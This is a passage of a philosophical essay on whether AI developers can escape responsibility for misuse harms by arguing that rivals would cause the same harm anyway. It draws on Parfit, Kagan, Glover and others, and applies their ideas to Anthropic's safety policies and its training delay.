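Until a law or an agreement binds every developer, each has to decide alone how well to protect a dangerous model. Suppose company A has no agreement with any of its four rivals and knows that they sell equally capable models with weak safeguards. A removes its own misuse filters to keep customers who find them annoying. Attackers then use A's model to make a weapon that kills 5,000 people. If A had kept its filters, the attackers would have used a rival's model and killed just as many.

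A can defend itself with a short argument:

1. An agent is responsible for a harm only if its act made a difference to that harm.
2. The attackers could have got the same help from any of the other four models, so A's act made no difference.
3. A is therefore not responsible for the harm.

Each rival could have made the same argument if the attackers had chosen its model, so if the argument is sound, no company is responsible for the 5,000 deaths. The attackers are to blame, but they may be dead or out of reach.

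Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem or the problem of collective impact. According to Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, it arises whenever enough people could avoid or reduce a serious harm by making some choice, but no one of them seems to make a difference by doing so. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, describes a forward-looking version, which holds that because one act makes no difference to the outcome, the outcome gives nobody a reason to refrain from that act. A could use this version to justify removing its filters, and the numbered version to escape responsibility after the attack.

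Step 2 is often false, as the earlier examples of independent accidents and imperfect substitution showed. In those cases A did make a difference, so the defence fails. If step 2 is true, the defence depends on whether step 1, the difference-making premise, is also true.

### Two shooters and a thousand torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked this premise in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person made a difference to whether he died. If only the effects of single acts count, neither acted wrongly, which Parfit considered absurd. He proposed that an act which harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

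Parfit kept a role for difference-making because the obvious alternative, crediting each participant with an equal share of the result, can lead people to make the wrong choice. Suppose four people are enough to rescue 100 trapped miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people alone. By joining, the fifth would get credit for 20 lives instead of ten, but the ten other people would die needlessly.

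Dividing the risk equally would mislead company A in the same way. If five interchangeable models create a 2% yearly risk, A's share is 0.4 percentage points. Suppose A can fund either filters that would stop no attack or research that would cut its accident risk by 0.1 percentage points. Judged by A's share, the filters look four times as valuable as the research, yet only the research would make anyone safer. Parfit's principle about sets of acts explains how A can do wrong without making a difference, but it does not make A's share of the total a measure of how much A can reduce the risk.

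Parfit's other well-known case is about effects too small to notice. A thousand torturers used to have one victim each. Each torturer turned the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim could not feel any single turn, but together the turns caused agony. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought that each torturer acts just as wrongly as before.

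A developer's release can cause serious harm in total while adding very little risk for any one person. If it raises everyone's yearly chance of death by one in a million, no individual has much to complain about, but across 8 billion people that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

### Who belongs to the group

If acts can be wrong as part of a set, we need to know which acts are in the set. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore defined the group that does the harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently, which here is the two shooters, X and Y.

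Under Parfit's definition, taken literally, none of the AI companies is responsible if there are fewer than five attackers, because the attackers are then the smallest group that could have prevented the attack. To apply the definition to the companies, we have to take the attackers' plans as given and ask which companies could together have stopped them. That is reasonable, but it goes beyond what Parfit wrote.

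If all five models are unguarded, the smallest such group is all five companies. If four companies have safeguards strong enough to defeat the attack and the fifth does not, the group is the fifth company alone. If the four then relax their safeguards because of the fifth, they join the group. A company that uses a clause that lets it match a careless rival may add nothing to the total risk, but on this definition it becomes one of the companies that together do the harm.

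More than one group can meet the definition. If five people stand on the platform where four are enough to save the miners, any two of them could have prevented the rescue by leaving, so there are ten smallest groups. Similarly, if an attack needed help from two different models, any four of the five companies could together have stopped it, and the definition does not determine which four are responsible.

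Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, suggests looking instead at what each act does. An act belongs to the set if it starts a process that would lead to the harm unless something else caused the harm first. In Petersson's example, the collapse of the Newfoundland cod, a fisherman may be right that the fish would have disappeared just as fast without his boat. He is still a participant because his fishing tended to deplete the stock, whether or not he had any ties to the other crews. Similarly, A becomes a participant by selling an unguarded model, while a company with good safeguards does not become one merely by being in the same industry.

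Petersson also allows that such an act can be right on balance. If X's shot also saved someone else's life, and the victim would have died anyway, X did the right thing. But X would have been wrong to shoot if X could have saved that life without shooting. Similarly, A's model may do a great deal of good, but that good does not justify taking the filters off if A could provide nearly all of it with them on.

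### Jackson's reply

The philosopher Frank Jackson agreed that something wrong happens when X and Y shoot, but thought that only the pair does wrong, because the pair could have spared the man and neither shooter could have done so alone. This view is consistent because a group can have properties that its members lack, just as several people who are each weak may be strong together.

Parfit came to accept this view. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he admitted that "the mistake was mine" and separated two meanings of "wrong". An act is objectively wrong if the agent ought not to do it given all the facts, and subjectively wrong if the agent ought not to do it given what there was reason to believe. Objectively, X and Y together acted wrongly, but neither did so individually. Blame depends on subjective wrongness, so each is to blame if he had reason to think that his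 own shot would kill the man.

Jackson's view doesn't solve the puzzle of the 5,000 deaths. Five competing companies have no shared board to make decisions and answer for them, as a single company does. Parfit held that only individuals can deserve blame, so saying that the five companies together acted wrongly doesn't yet blame anyone.

Blame depends on what each company had reason to believe. Jackson doubted that a real shooter could ever be certain that the other's shot would make his own unnecessary. Similarly, company A would need good evidence that the harm would have been just as great without it. If it lacked that evidence, it risked other people's lives.

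Parfit also considered agents who know that they can't prevent a harm alone. If trying has no downside and there is any chance that enough others will try too, each ought to try. If trying has a downside, a futile attempt makes things slightly worse, so each has to weigh that downside against the chance that the others will join in. A is in this second situation, which resembles the stag hunt described earlier.

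### A small chance of a large harm

In *Do I Make a Difference*, Kagan (2011) defends a modified form of the difference-making premise within consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. The central example is a shop that orders 25 more chickens whenever it has sold 25. One purchase probably changes nothing, but it has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds. On average, each purchase therefore causes one more chicken to suffer.

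More exactly, a purchase matters only if the day's total is a multiple of 25. If the shop sells 67 chickens, it orders two more crates, just as it would have after selling 66. No buyer makes a difference that day, not even the one who takes the 50th bird. But the buyers can't know the total in advance, so Kagan thinks they should still count each purchase as one chicken's suffering.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, replies that people often know more than this. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 next month if he sold more than 18,000. If a purchase had a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the larger print run, it would add one shirt on average. The real chance is far lower because sales never come close to 18,001.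 Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers. One person's chance of changing the outcome depends less on how many people are involved than on how far the total is from the threshold.

Nefsky raises a different problem for Kagan's claim that every such case, even that of the torturers, contains a tipping point. Kagan argues that a victim who says "no" when asked about pain before the first switch, and "yes" after the thousandth, must change the answer somewhere in between, so at least one switch makes a noticeable difference. Nefsky doubts that there has to be such a sharp boundary. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a critic's discussion of a later article, Nefsky also poses a dilemma for arguments like Kagan's, in which the individual has either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a very tiny one.

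Kagan concedes that if a buyer had reliable information that the shop would sell exactly 66 other chickens that day, a consequentialist would have no objection to the 67th purchase, unless it encouraged other people to buy chickens. He leaves such influence aside but says it is often significant and may be decisive.

### Five developers instead of billions of emitters

Neither half of Nefsky's dilemma describes a frontier developer well. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and one unguarded model is enough to create a 2% yearly chance of it, or 20,000 expected deaths a year. A's filters save lives only if all four rivals also have strong safeguards. If each rival independently has a 50% chance of introducing them this year, there is a 6.25% chance that all four will, so A's filters prevent 1,250 expected deaths.

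If each rival's chance is only 10%, the chance that all four act is 1 in 10,000, and A's filters prevent two expected deaths a year. An equal share of the total would be 4,000, which A's expected effect reaches only if each rival is about 67% likely to act. Budolfson is therefore right that the average can be a poor guide, but preventing two expected deaths a year is still a strong reason to keep filters that cost little.

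The rivals' decisions are unlikely to be independent, which makes A's filters more valuable. If there is a 10% chance of a new law or a shocking accident that would make all four act together, A's filters prevent 2,000 expected deaths instead of two.

A also should not ignore a chance just because it is small. Parfit imagined nuclear engineers who disregard any risk of one in a million. A reactor has many components, and if each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe will soon happen.

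The same reasoning is harder to apply to climate change. Galvin and Harris (2014) argue that individuals' inability to affect the climate undermines both Kagan's appeal to expected effects and Thomas Pogge's argument that our actions violate the rights of the world's poor. Even if they are right about one driver among more than a billion, one AI developer among five has a much better chance of changing the outcome.

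In one respect, though, having only a few developers strengthens the excuse. A driver can't check what everyone else is doing, but A can test its rivals' models and may find that all four are easy to misuse. That would put A closer to Kagan's well-informed buyer. But A's rivals are also watching A, and several developers have policies that refer to competitors' safeguards. Kagan left aside influence on others, which may be the most important effect of A's decision.

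A doesn't need this reasoning when developers' accidents are independent. Kagan notes in passing that the size of the group is irrelevant if each agent has its own chance of causing a disaster regardless of what the others do.

### Contributors who make no difference

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considers a Sunday drive, taken just for fun, in a car that burns a lot of petrol. He tests several moral principles and finds none that makes the drive wrong, because it will make global warming no better or worse. He argues that governments do have an obligation to act, and that individuals should press them to do so.

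Sinnott-Armstrong holds some people responsible for harm even when their actions make no difference. Suppose three people are enough to push a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and five are already pushing. If a sixth joins in, Sinnott-Armstrong still counts that unnecessary push as a cause of the passenger's death, because the sixth person means to do harm and because pushing cars off cliffs is unusual. The Sunday driver, by contrast, intends no harm and is doing something millions of people do.

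Company A falls between these two. It doesn't want anyone to die, but very few organisations could sell an unguarded model that helps people make weapons. Its conduct is therefore much harder to treat as part of the normal background than a drive is. Even if A qualified for the driver's excuse, it would still have to work for regulation. The exception in Anthropic's 2025 policy came with a similar duty to press the government to act.

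In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz drops the difference-making premise and argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, however little difference they make. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. The firestorm would have been about as bad without any one crew, but every crew meant to do its part in the raid.

A and its rivals have no joint plan, so A is not doing its part in anything the five are doing together, as it would be if they had secretly agreed to weaken their safeguards. Kutz's principle applies more easily inside the company. The engineers who removed the filters and the managers who told them to were knowingly carrying out a shared project, and none of them can excuse themselves by saying that a colleague would have done the work instead. Kutz thought people could also bear a weaker kind of responsibility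 for harms that nobody organises, such as pollution, through the way of life they share. That might cover A, but the weaker the tie between participants, the less it explains why each is responsible.

Katz, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, similarly doubts that consumers join a group action when they buy a product. Katz argues instead that a purchase contributes causally to a wrong even when so many others buy the product that one purchase makes no difference. This reasoning fits A's case better than Kutz's does, because it doesn't require a common purpose.

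In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky asks what an individual can do towards preventing a harm. An act can help to bring about a good outcome if it could be part of what causes that outcome and if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail partly because too few people act in that way. For example, in one of Parfit's cases, a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for wounded men in the desert. Another pint can help as long as the cart might still end up short, but once the cart is full, any more water spills over.

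If the other four developers might still adopt strong safeguards, developer A can help prevent an attack by keeping its own filters, and it doesn't need to show that its decision will be the one that matters. If the other four will certainly never change, A's filters can't help. This argument gives A a reason to keep its filters but doesn't establish how strong that reason is.

Walsh accepts that individuals can contribute in this way but denies that they are therefore obliged to, and places the responsibility on the collective. That may work for a nation with a government, but five competing companies can act as a collective only if some of them first organise it.

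### Causing harm, deserving blame, owing repair and organising a solution

A's responsibility involves at least four questions: whether A caused the deaths, whether it deserves blame, whether it owes the victims anything, and whether it must help prevent the next attack. In its defence, A treats these as a single question with a yes-or-no answer.

Causing a harm is different from making a difference to it. Petersson describes a case in which X has poisoned a man and Y shoots him before the poison works. Y's shot makes almost no difference, since the man was about to die, but Y, not X, causes his death. By the same reasoning, developer A is one of the causes of the deaths if the attackers used its model, even though they could have used another.

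Carolina Sartorio describes how we usually think about cases where someone acts wrongly but another person causes the harm. If a sniper and another person both fire at a victim and only the sniper's bullet hits, we hold the other person responsible for trying to kill, but not for the death. Similarly, if the attackers had used B's model, A would not be responsible for the 5,000 deaths. It would be responsible for carelessness, because it was trying to make money, not to kill anyone.

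Philosophers dispute whether A then deserves less blame than B. On what Parfit calls the Causal View, blame depends partly on the harm an agent did. On the Kantian View, which Parfit prefers, it depends only on what the agent intended and tried to do, because nobody deserves more blame for having worse luck. The table assumes that A removed its filters without good evidence that this was harmless.

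| What happened next | Did A cause the deaths? | Blame on the Causal View | Blame on the Kantian View | Does A owe repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers used A's model | Yes | Most | The same in every case | Yes |
| Attackers used B's model | No | Less | The same in every case | Disputed |
| Nobody attacked | There were none | Least | The same in every case | No |

If A did have good evidence that its filters would stop nothing, A is easier to defend on the Kantian View. It then neither intended nor expected to add to the harm, and its motives become important. Parfit's examples are people who shoot because they are under orders, or to shield each other from responsibility. Some such motives deserve blame, but others may not.

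A company is no less to blame for a harm because other companies are also responsible. Parfit points out that blame is not a fixed quantity to be shared out, so two murderers do not each deserve half the blame of one. Five careless companies may likewise each be fully to blame.

Repair is different, because the victims' losses are a more or less fixed amount that needs paying once. Fischer and Ennis, in *Causation and Liability*, ask whether people should have to pay only for harm they have caused. They discuss two quail hunters who both fired carelessly towards a third. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell which gun it had come from. Only one of them injured him, but it seems unfair that he should bear the cost because he can't prove which. After an AI-assisted attack, investigators may be equally unable to tell whose model the attackers used, especially if they ran it on their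 own computers. There is then a moral case for all the careless companies to contribute. (The courts have rules of their own for such cases.)

A has a duty to help organise a solution whether or not an attack has happened, and regardless of whose model was involved. Parfit argued in 1984 that people should not only choose the best act available to them but also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and persuade it to do so if they can. Careful companies have this duty as well as careless ones. For A, it might mean publishing evidence about the danger, supporting a law that would also bind A, or promising to restore its filters if the others do the same. A has only four rivals to persuade, so it has less excuse for not trying than a driver has.

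The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four kinds of group responsibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* lists. In one of them, a group is at fault without each member being at fault. In his example, the passengers on a train could have overpowered a lone gunman who was robbing them by rushing him together, but anyone who moved first risked being shot. Five developers might be in this position if each had honestly sought an agreement and failed, though a developer that never tried would be individually at fault.

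### When "everyone else does it" is an excuse

Critics of A's defence object that we rarely accept it where lives are at risk. Few people would excuse a bar owner for serving an obviously drunk customer who was about to drive home, even if the bar next door would have served him. A weaker comparison is a laboratory that might start a pandemic, which is not excused by another laboratory's equal carelessness. Each laboratory adds a separate risk, whereas A claims to add none. A sells to millions of customers and can't pick out the dangerous ones as easily as the bar owner can, but filters exist to catch some of them.

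The excuse is sometimes reasonable. *When is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) describes a case in which everyone else is certain to cause a harm whatever one person does. There is then no point in that person making a sacrifice, and the fault lies with the others. If A's four rivals were reckless and nothing could change their behaviour, A could likewise say that its filters would be a pointless sacrifice and that the fault lay with its rivals.

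The essay makes this defence much harder to use by adding that an excuse is objectionable when people who all follow it correctly together cause the harm. Suppose all five companies follow the rule that they may weaken their safeguards if their rivals' safeguards are weak. Once all five have weak safeguards, the rule allows each to keep them weak, and the danger can continue indefinitely. A cannot then call the other four the bad actors, because they are doing what A does for the same reason.

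Parfit describes a case in which it is permissible even to kill someone because of what another person has already done. X has given a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save somebody else by an act that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, because there is no better way to save the other person and the poisoned man loses only a few painful minutes.

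A developer could be in a similar position. Suppose attackers are already using a rival's model to find flaws in hospital software, and A's filters stop the hospitals' engineers from using A's model to find and repair the same flaws. A would have a good reason to remove those filters for the engineers. If it could verify who they were and limit access to them, it would not have the same reason to remove the filters for everyone.

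## The argument that other developers would do it anyway

A developer may sincerely wish that nobody would build a dangerous model and still argue that somebody will, whatever it decides. This replacement argument has a weak and a strong version, which need different evidence. The weak version concludes that holding back would be useless:

1. If this developer held back, another would do the same thing and the public would be no safer.
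2. A developer has a reason to hold back only if that would make the public safer.
3. This developer therefore has no reason to hold back.

The strong version concludes that holding back would do harm:

1. If this developer held back, others would go ahead without it.
2. Total risk is lower with this developer in the race than without it.
3. A developer should do whatever makes total risk lowest, given what the others will do.
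4. This developer should therefore go ahead.

A company can't justify the same decision with both the weak version of the argument, in which its presence makes no difference, and the strong version, in which its presence makes the world safer.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book, describes George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man replies that if George refuses the job, it will go to someone who would probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

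The first half of this reply is the weak argument, and the second half is the strong one. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams objects that this ignores the special responsibility people have for their own acts but not for those of others.

Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of the 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", starts from a similar example of a scientist. Glover notes that the weak argument would excuse almost anything, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a concentration camp guard. Yet he thinks anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to refute. One possible reply, which Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, is to refuse to be the person who brings the evil about. He objects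 that this keeps one's own hands clean while other people probably suffer as a result.

Glover himself answers the argument by counting the side effects. A scientist who takes the weapons job gives up the chance to do something useful elsewhere, and makes such work more respectable among colleagues. One who refuses on principle can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover adds that there may be a "spiral", in which people do something because many others are doing it, as when they sell a falling currency. But he concedes that side effects will not always settle the matter, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have good reason to take the job.

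Williams similarly thinks that George is not a public enough figure to set a precedent. A frontier developer is public enough, and even one of its employees can be. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon said the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. Anthropic can hire someone else to do Coxon's research, but the resignation has still been publicized.

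George also differs from a company because he would be filling a vacancy. The laboratory will employ one chemist whether or not he accepts, so his refusal changes only who does the work. The number of frontier developers is not fixed. If one of them had never existed, some of its staff and investors would have gone to its rivals, and others would have done something else. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). For others to have fully replaced Anthropic, nearly all of that money would have had to fund equally dangerous work elsewhere.

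### Complete and partial replacement

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014), a charity worker saves ten lives a week, but the person who would otherwise have had the job would have saved nine. The worker therefore makes a difference of one life a week. The difference someone makes by causing harm can be calculated the same way.

An AI developer's replacement is complete only if a rival would offer the same capability on the same date, with equally good safeguards, to the same users. Suppose A's new model would create a 2.4% chance of a catastrophic attack in its first year. If A holds back, a rival releases a similar model three months later, so that model is available for only three-quarters of the year. It gives attackers 90% as much help, and only 80% of A's would-be attackers find it and manage to use it. If its safeguards are as good as A's, the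 risk it creates that year is

2.4% × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.3%

A's restraint lowers the risk by 1.1 percentage points, or nearly half, even though the rival is fairly close to A in every respect. In the second year the reduction falls to 0.7 points, because it no longer includes any benefit from delay.

Differences in safeguards can turn this benefit into a loss. The table shows how the result changes with how many attacks get past the rival's safeguards, compared with A's, when everything else stays the same.

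| Attacks that get past the rival's safeguards | First-year risk if A holds back | Effect of A's restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many as with A's | 0.65% | 1.75 points safer |
| The same number | 1.30% | 1.10 points safer |
| Twice as many | 2.59% | 0.19 points more dangerous |
| Three times as many | 3.89% | 1.49 points more dangerous |

The weak argument is exactly right only when the two effects cancel, which happens here when the rival lets through about 1.85 times as many attacks as A. If the ratio is lower, A has a reason to hold back, and if it is higher, A can begin to make the strong argument.

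A developer near the balance point might say that the remaining difference is too small to matter. Glover argues against this with an example in which a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's plate of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers all go without lunch again. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, an imperceptible contribution counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm rather than as zero.

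A delay probably matters most when people can use the extra time. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anyone who believes this can't say that a developer's release makes no difference because a rival would release a similar model a year later.

### The case against pausing alone

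Anthropic's current policy contains a short version of the strong argument. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moves, and the careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

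The claim is a forecast, and it depends on how careful the remaining developers are. If they were about as careful as the company that paused, that company would lose its position, but the public would not be much less safe. The forecast is also about a company that stops altogether, whereas one that slows down a little may keep most of its influence and research.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's training delay illustrated the argument with numbers. Suppose a company thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company develops it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. The company would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely, because a competitor would develop the AI instead.

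The gap of 20 points overstates what the company gains by continuing, because it may not reach the capability first. With five evenly matched developers, it has a one in five chance. The overall chance of a good outcome if it continues is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 60%, or 64%, which is 4 points higher than the 60% chance if it stops.

That gain disappears if the company's presence makes its rivals hurry and lowers their chance of success from 60% to 55%, since 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 55% is 60%. If the company's example instead raises their chance to 65%, the total rises to 68%. A one-point change in the rivals' safety affects the total four times as much as a one-point change in the company's own. The strong argument for such a company therefore depends mainly on its influence over the others.

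### Does Anthropic make its rivals safer?

In November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company was founded on the theory that a careful developer could, through its influence, leave the world in less danger from AI than if that developer had never existed. Rivals would adopt the safety techniques it published and match the practices that attracted talented staff, and its public analyses of risk would improve oversight. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks Anthropic's record has borne it out. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

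The strong argument needs four factual claims to be true of Anthropic.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Others would go ahead if Anthropic stopped | How rivals respond to a long pause by one developer | The closeness of the race; no long pause has tested it |
| Anthropic's models are safer than those that would replace them | Outside comparisons of safeguards and incidents | Mainly the company's own reports on its safeguards |
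| Rivals become safer because of Anthropic | Practices they would not have adopted without it | Similar safety policies, similar filters and Amodei's experience of recruiting |
| Anthropic does not speed rivals up by enough to cancel these benefits | An estimate of how fast they would move without it | Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field |

The third claim has the most specific evidence. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February 2026, it also reviewed what the original policy had achieved. It noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original policy. It also noted that some companies had introduced similar filters against biological weapons, and that the policy's principles had helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union.

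The timing fits Amodei's account but doesn't establish it, because all three companies may have been responding to METR's 2023 proposal. The review also lists disappointments. Anthropic had hoped its capability thresholds would create agreement about the risks, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments moved slowly, and the strongest protections might be impossible without collective action.

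Companies can also follow one another in weakening their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark on how much had changed since some companies broadly prohibited military work. Tegmark pointed to efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others to work with the military. Anthropic had loosened its own safety commitments five months before the article. A measure of Anthropic's influence on the industry would have to count both the commitments that rivals made because of it and those they dropped because of it.

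Amodei also cites his experience that rival employers take more interest in a responsible practice after candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes this effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other employers about the practice's importance. Employers may also take an interest in a practice without adopting it.

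The strong argument may also depend on the person doing the harmful job less effectively than a replacement would. MacAskill discusses Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. George, too, would have done less weapons research than his zealous replacement. Both cases are persuasive partly for this reason.

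Anthropic's strategy requires it to develop highly capable AI, because Amodei thinks the Race to the Top works best for the company in the lead. A closer parallel to Schindler would be a developer that took investors' money and made little progress towards dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could influence other companies from second place, and he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, copying those practices would not make the other companies safe enough to justify speeding up AI development.

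### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and calls its conduct a reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. The signatories include David Krueger, who attacked the use of marginal risk, and Christopher Kutz, who wrote *Complicity*.

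A defender of Anthropic could accept that the company is unsafe and still make the strong argument, because an unsafe company may be better than whatever would replace it. The statement is mainly about absolute risk and the company's honesty, and it contains no estimate of what total risk would be without Anthropic. But two of its accusations are also relevant to the strong argument.

If Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts people and money that would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI, the company enlarges the race as well as changing who is in it. And if it weakens its pledges under commercial pressure, it may lose the safety advantage that was supposed to justify its presence. MacAskill considers a similar danger, that idealists who take lucrative jobs will slowly adopt their colleagues' values. He suggests that they declare their intentions publicly or even bind themselves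 with a legal deed. A safety policy is also a public declaration, but the company can change it.

Amodei answers some of this in an essay published 12 days after the statement. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company. His proposed law would also bind Anthropic, though Karpf's worry that a limit can protect the leader still applies.

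Glover writes that a scientist who takes the weapons job for subtle utilitarian reasons can still campaign against such research, but less effectively, because people will think the scientist a hypocrite. Anthropic has the same problem whenever it argues for a slower race, even if its reasons for taking part are good. But it can also speak about the technology with an authority that an outsider might lack.

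### When every developer makes the same argument

Critics also object that any developer can reason this way, so all of them go ahead. Suppose there is no risk if nobody builds advanced AI, a 10% risk if any four of five companies build it, and a 9% risk if all five do, because each makes the others a little more careful. Each company can truthfully say that leaving would raise the total risk by one percentage point. So all five stay, and the public faces a 9% risk that it would have avoided if all five had stopped.

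The objection therefore shows that we can't decide whether all five should go ahead by taking the other companies' conduct as given, even if each company is right about the effect of leaving on its own. We have to compare the 9% risk with zero and weigh the difference against the benefits of the technology.

Glover explains why asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair version of the question must describe the act in full. We should ask what would happen if every scientist took a chemical weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, not what would happen if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. The answer is then the same as for one scientist. Using a version that ignores what others will do can lead to disaster. A state that disarms because it would be good if all states did so may be destroyed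 if it is the only one.

Many defenders of the strong argument think the race with China is like this. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

The companies' claims are also less likely to be true than in the example. If each of the five claims to be more careful than the average of its rivals, at least one must be mistaken, and each has a large financial stake in its answer. Glover considers a similar worry, that most people don't reason subtly and tend to favour themselves. *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of his essay for an ethics course, describes the danger as people rationalising terrible behaviour "with specious arguments". Glover replies that people who care about consequences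 would notice a harmful spiral and change course. AI companies might do the same, but some of the harm could be irreversible by the time they noticed.

A developer that relies on the strong argument should at least want an agreement that would make the argument unnecessary. Anthropic partly meets this test, because Amodei asks for laws that would slow every company down but does not want the companies to stop.

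Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for going further. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would resume as slowly as it could without losing. It also accepts a form of the replacement argument, but only after a serious attempt to find out whether the other side would stop.

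### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks allows a rough estimate of what one company can achieve alone. Lifland reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure comes from simulations using the AI Futures Project's quantitative model of AI progress, in which the company postpones pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but continues its other research and development. Lifland thinks the actual effect is slightly larger.

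Anthropic has to wait two to three weeks for each day gained. The gain is also less than a hundredth of the year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. It is probably this small partly because researchers can keep improving their methods during the pause, so the next training run starts later but with better methods.

The figure is low partly because Anthropic acted alone and partly because of the kind of restraint involved. Lifland also modelled Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research. If Anthropic kept to this policy throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone it by about two months. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these waits apply repeatedly and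 the training delay happens once. Still, a company that wants to gain time would do better to limit how it uses its models than to postpone a single training run.

Even a delay of a few days has value. Glover warns of an illusion of scale, in which a real benefit seems negligible because the problem is so large. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and each extra month of preparation lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points. A delay of two and a half days would then save about 830 lives on average.

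The estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei said the purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and success would make that model safer regardless of when those capabilities arrive. The estimate also leaves out any effect on rivals and governments. If Anthropic's example had a 10% chance of leading to the two-month postponement that Lifland expects from a longer wait, the expected postponement would be about six days, at least twice the direct effect. Lifland's group wants a larger pause partly to signal seriousness to China. But a less careful rival might use the six weeks to move ahead instead of following Anthropic's example.

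A signal also has to be believable. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the company gave up little by delaying, and its rivals could infer little from the delay about its willingness to hold back. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Evaluators with access to the company's training schedule could check without waiting for a whistleblower.

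## How courts treat harm with several contributors

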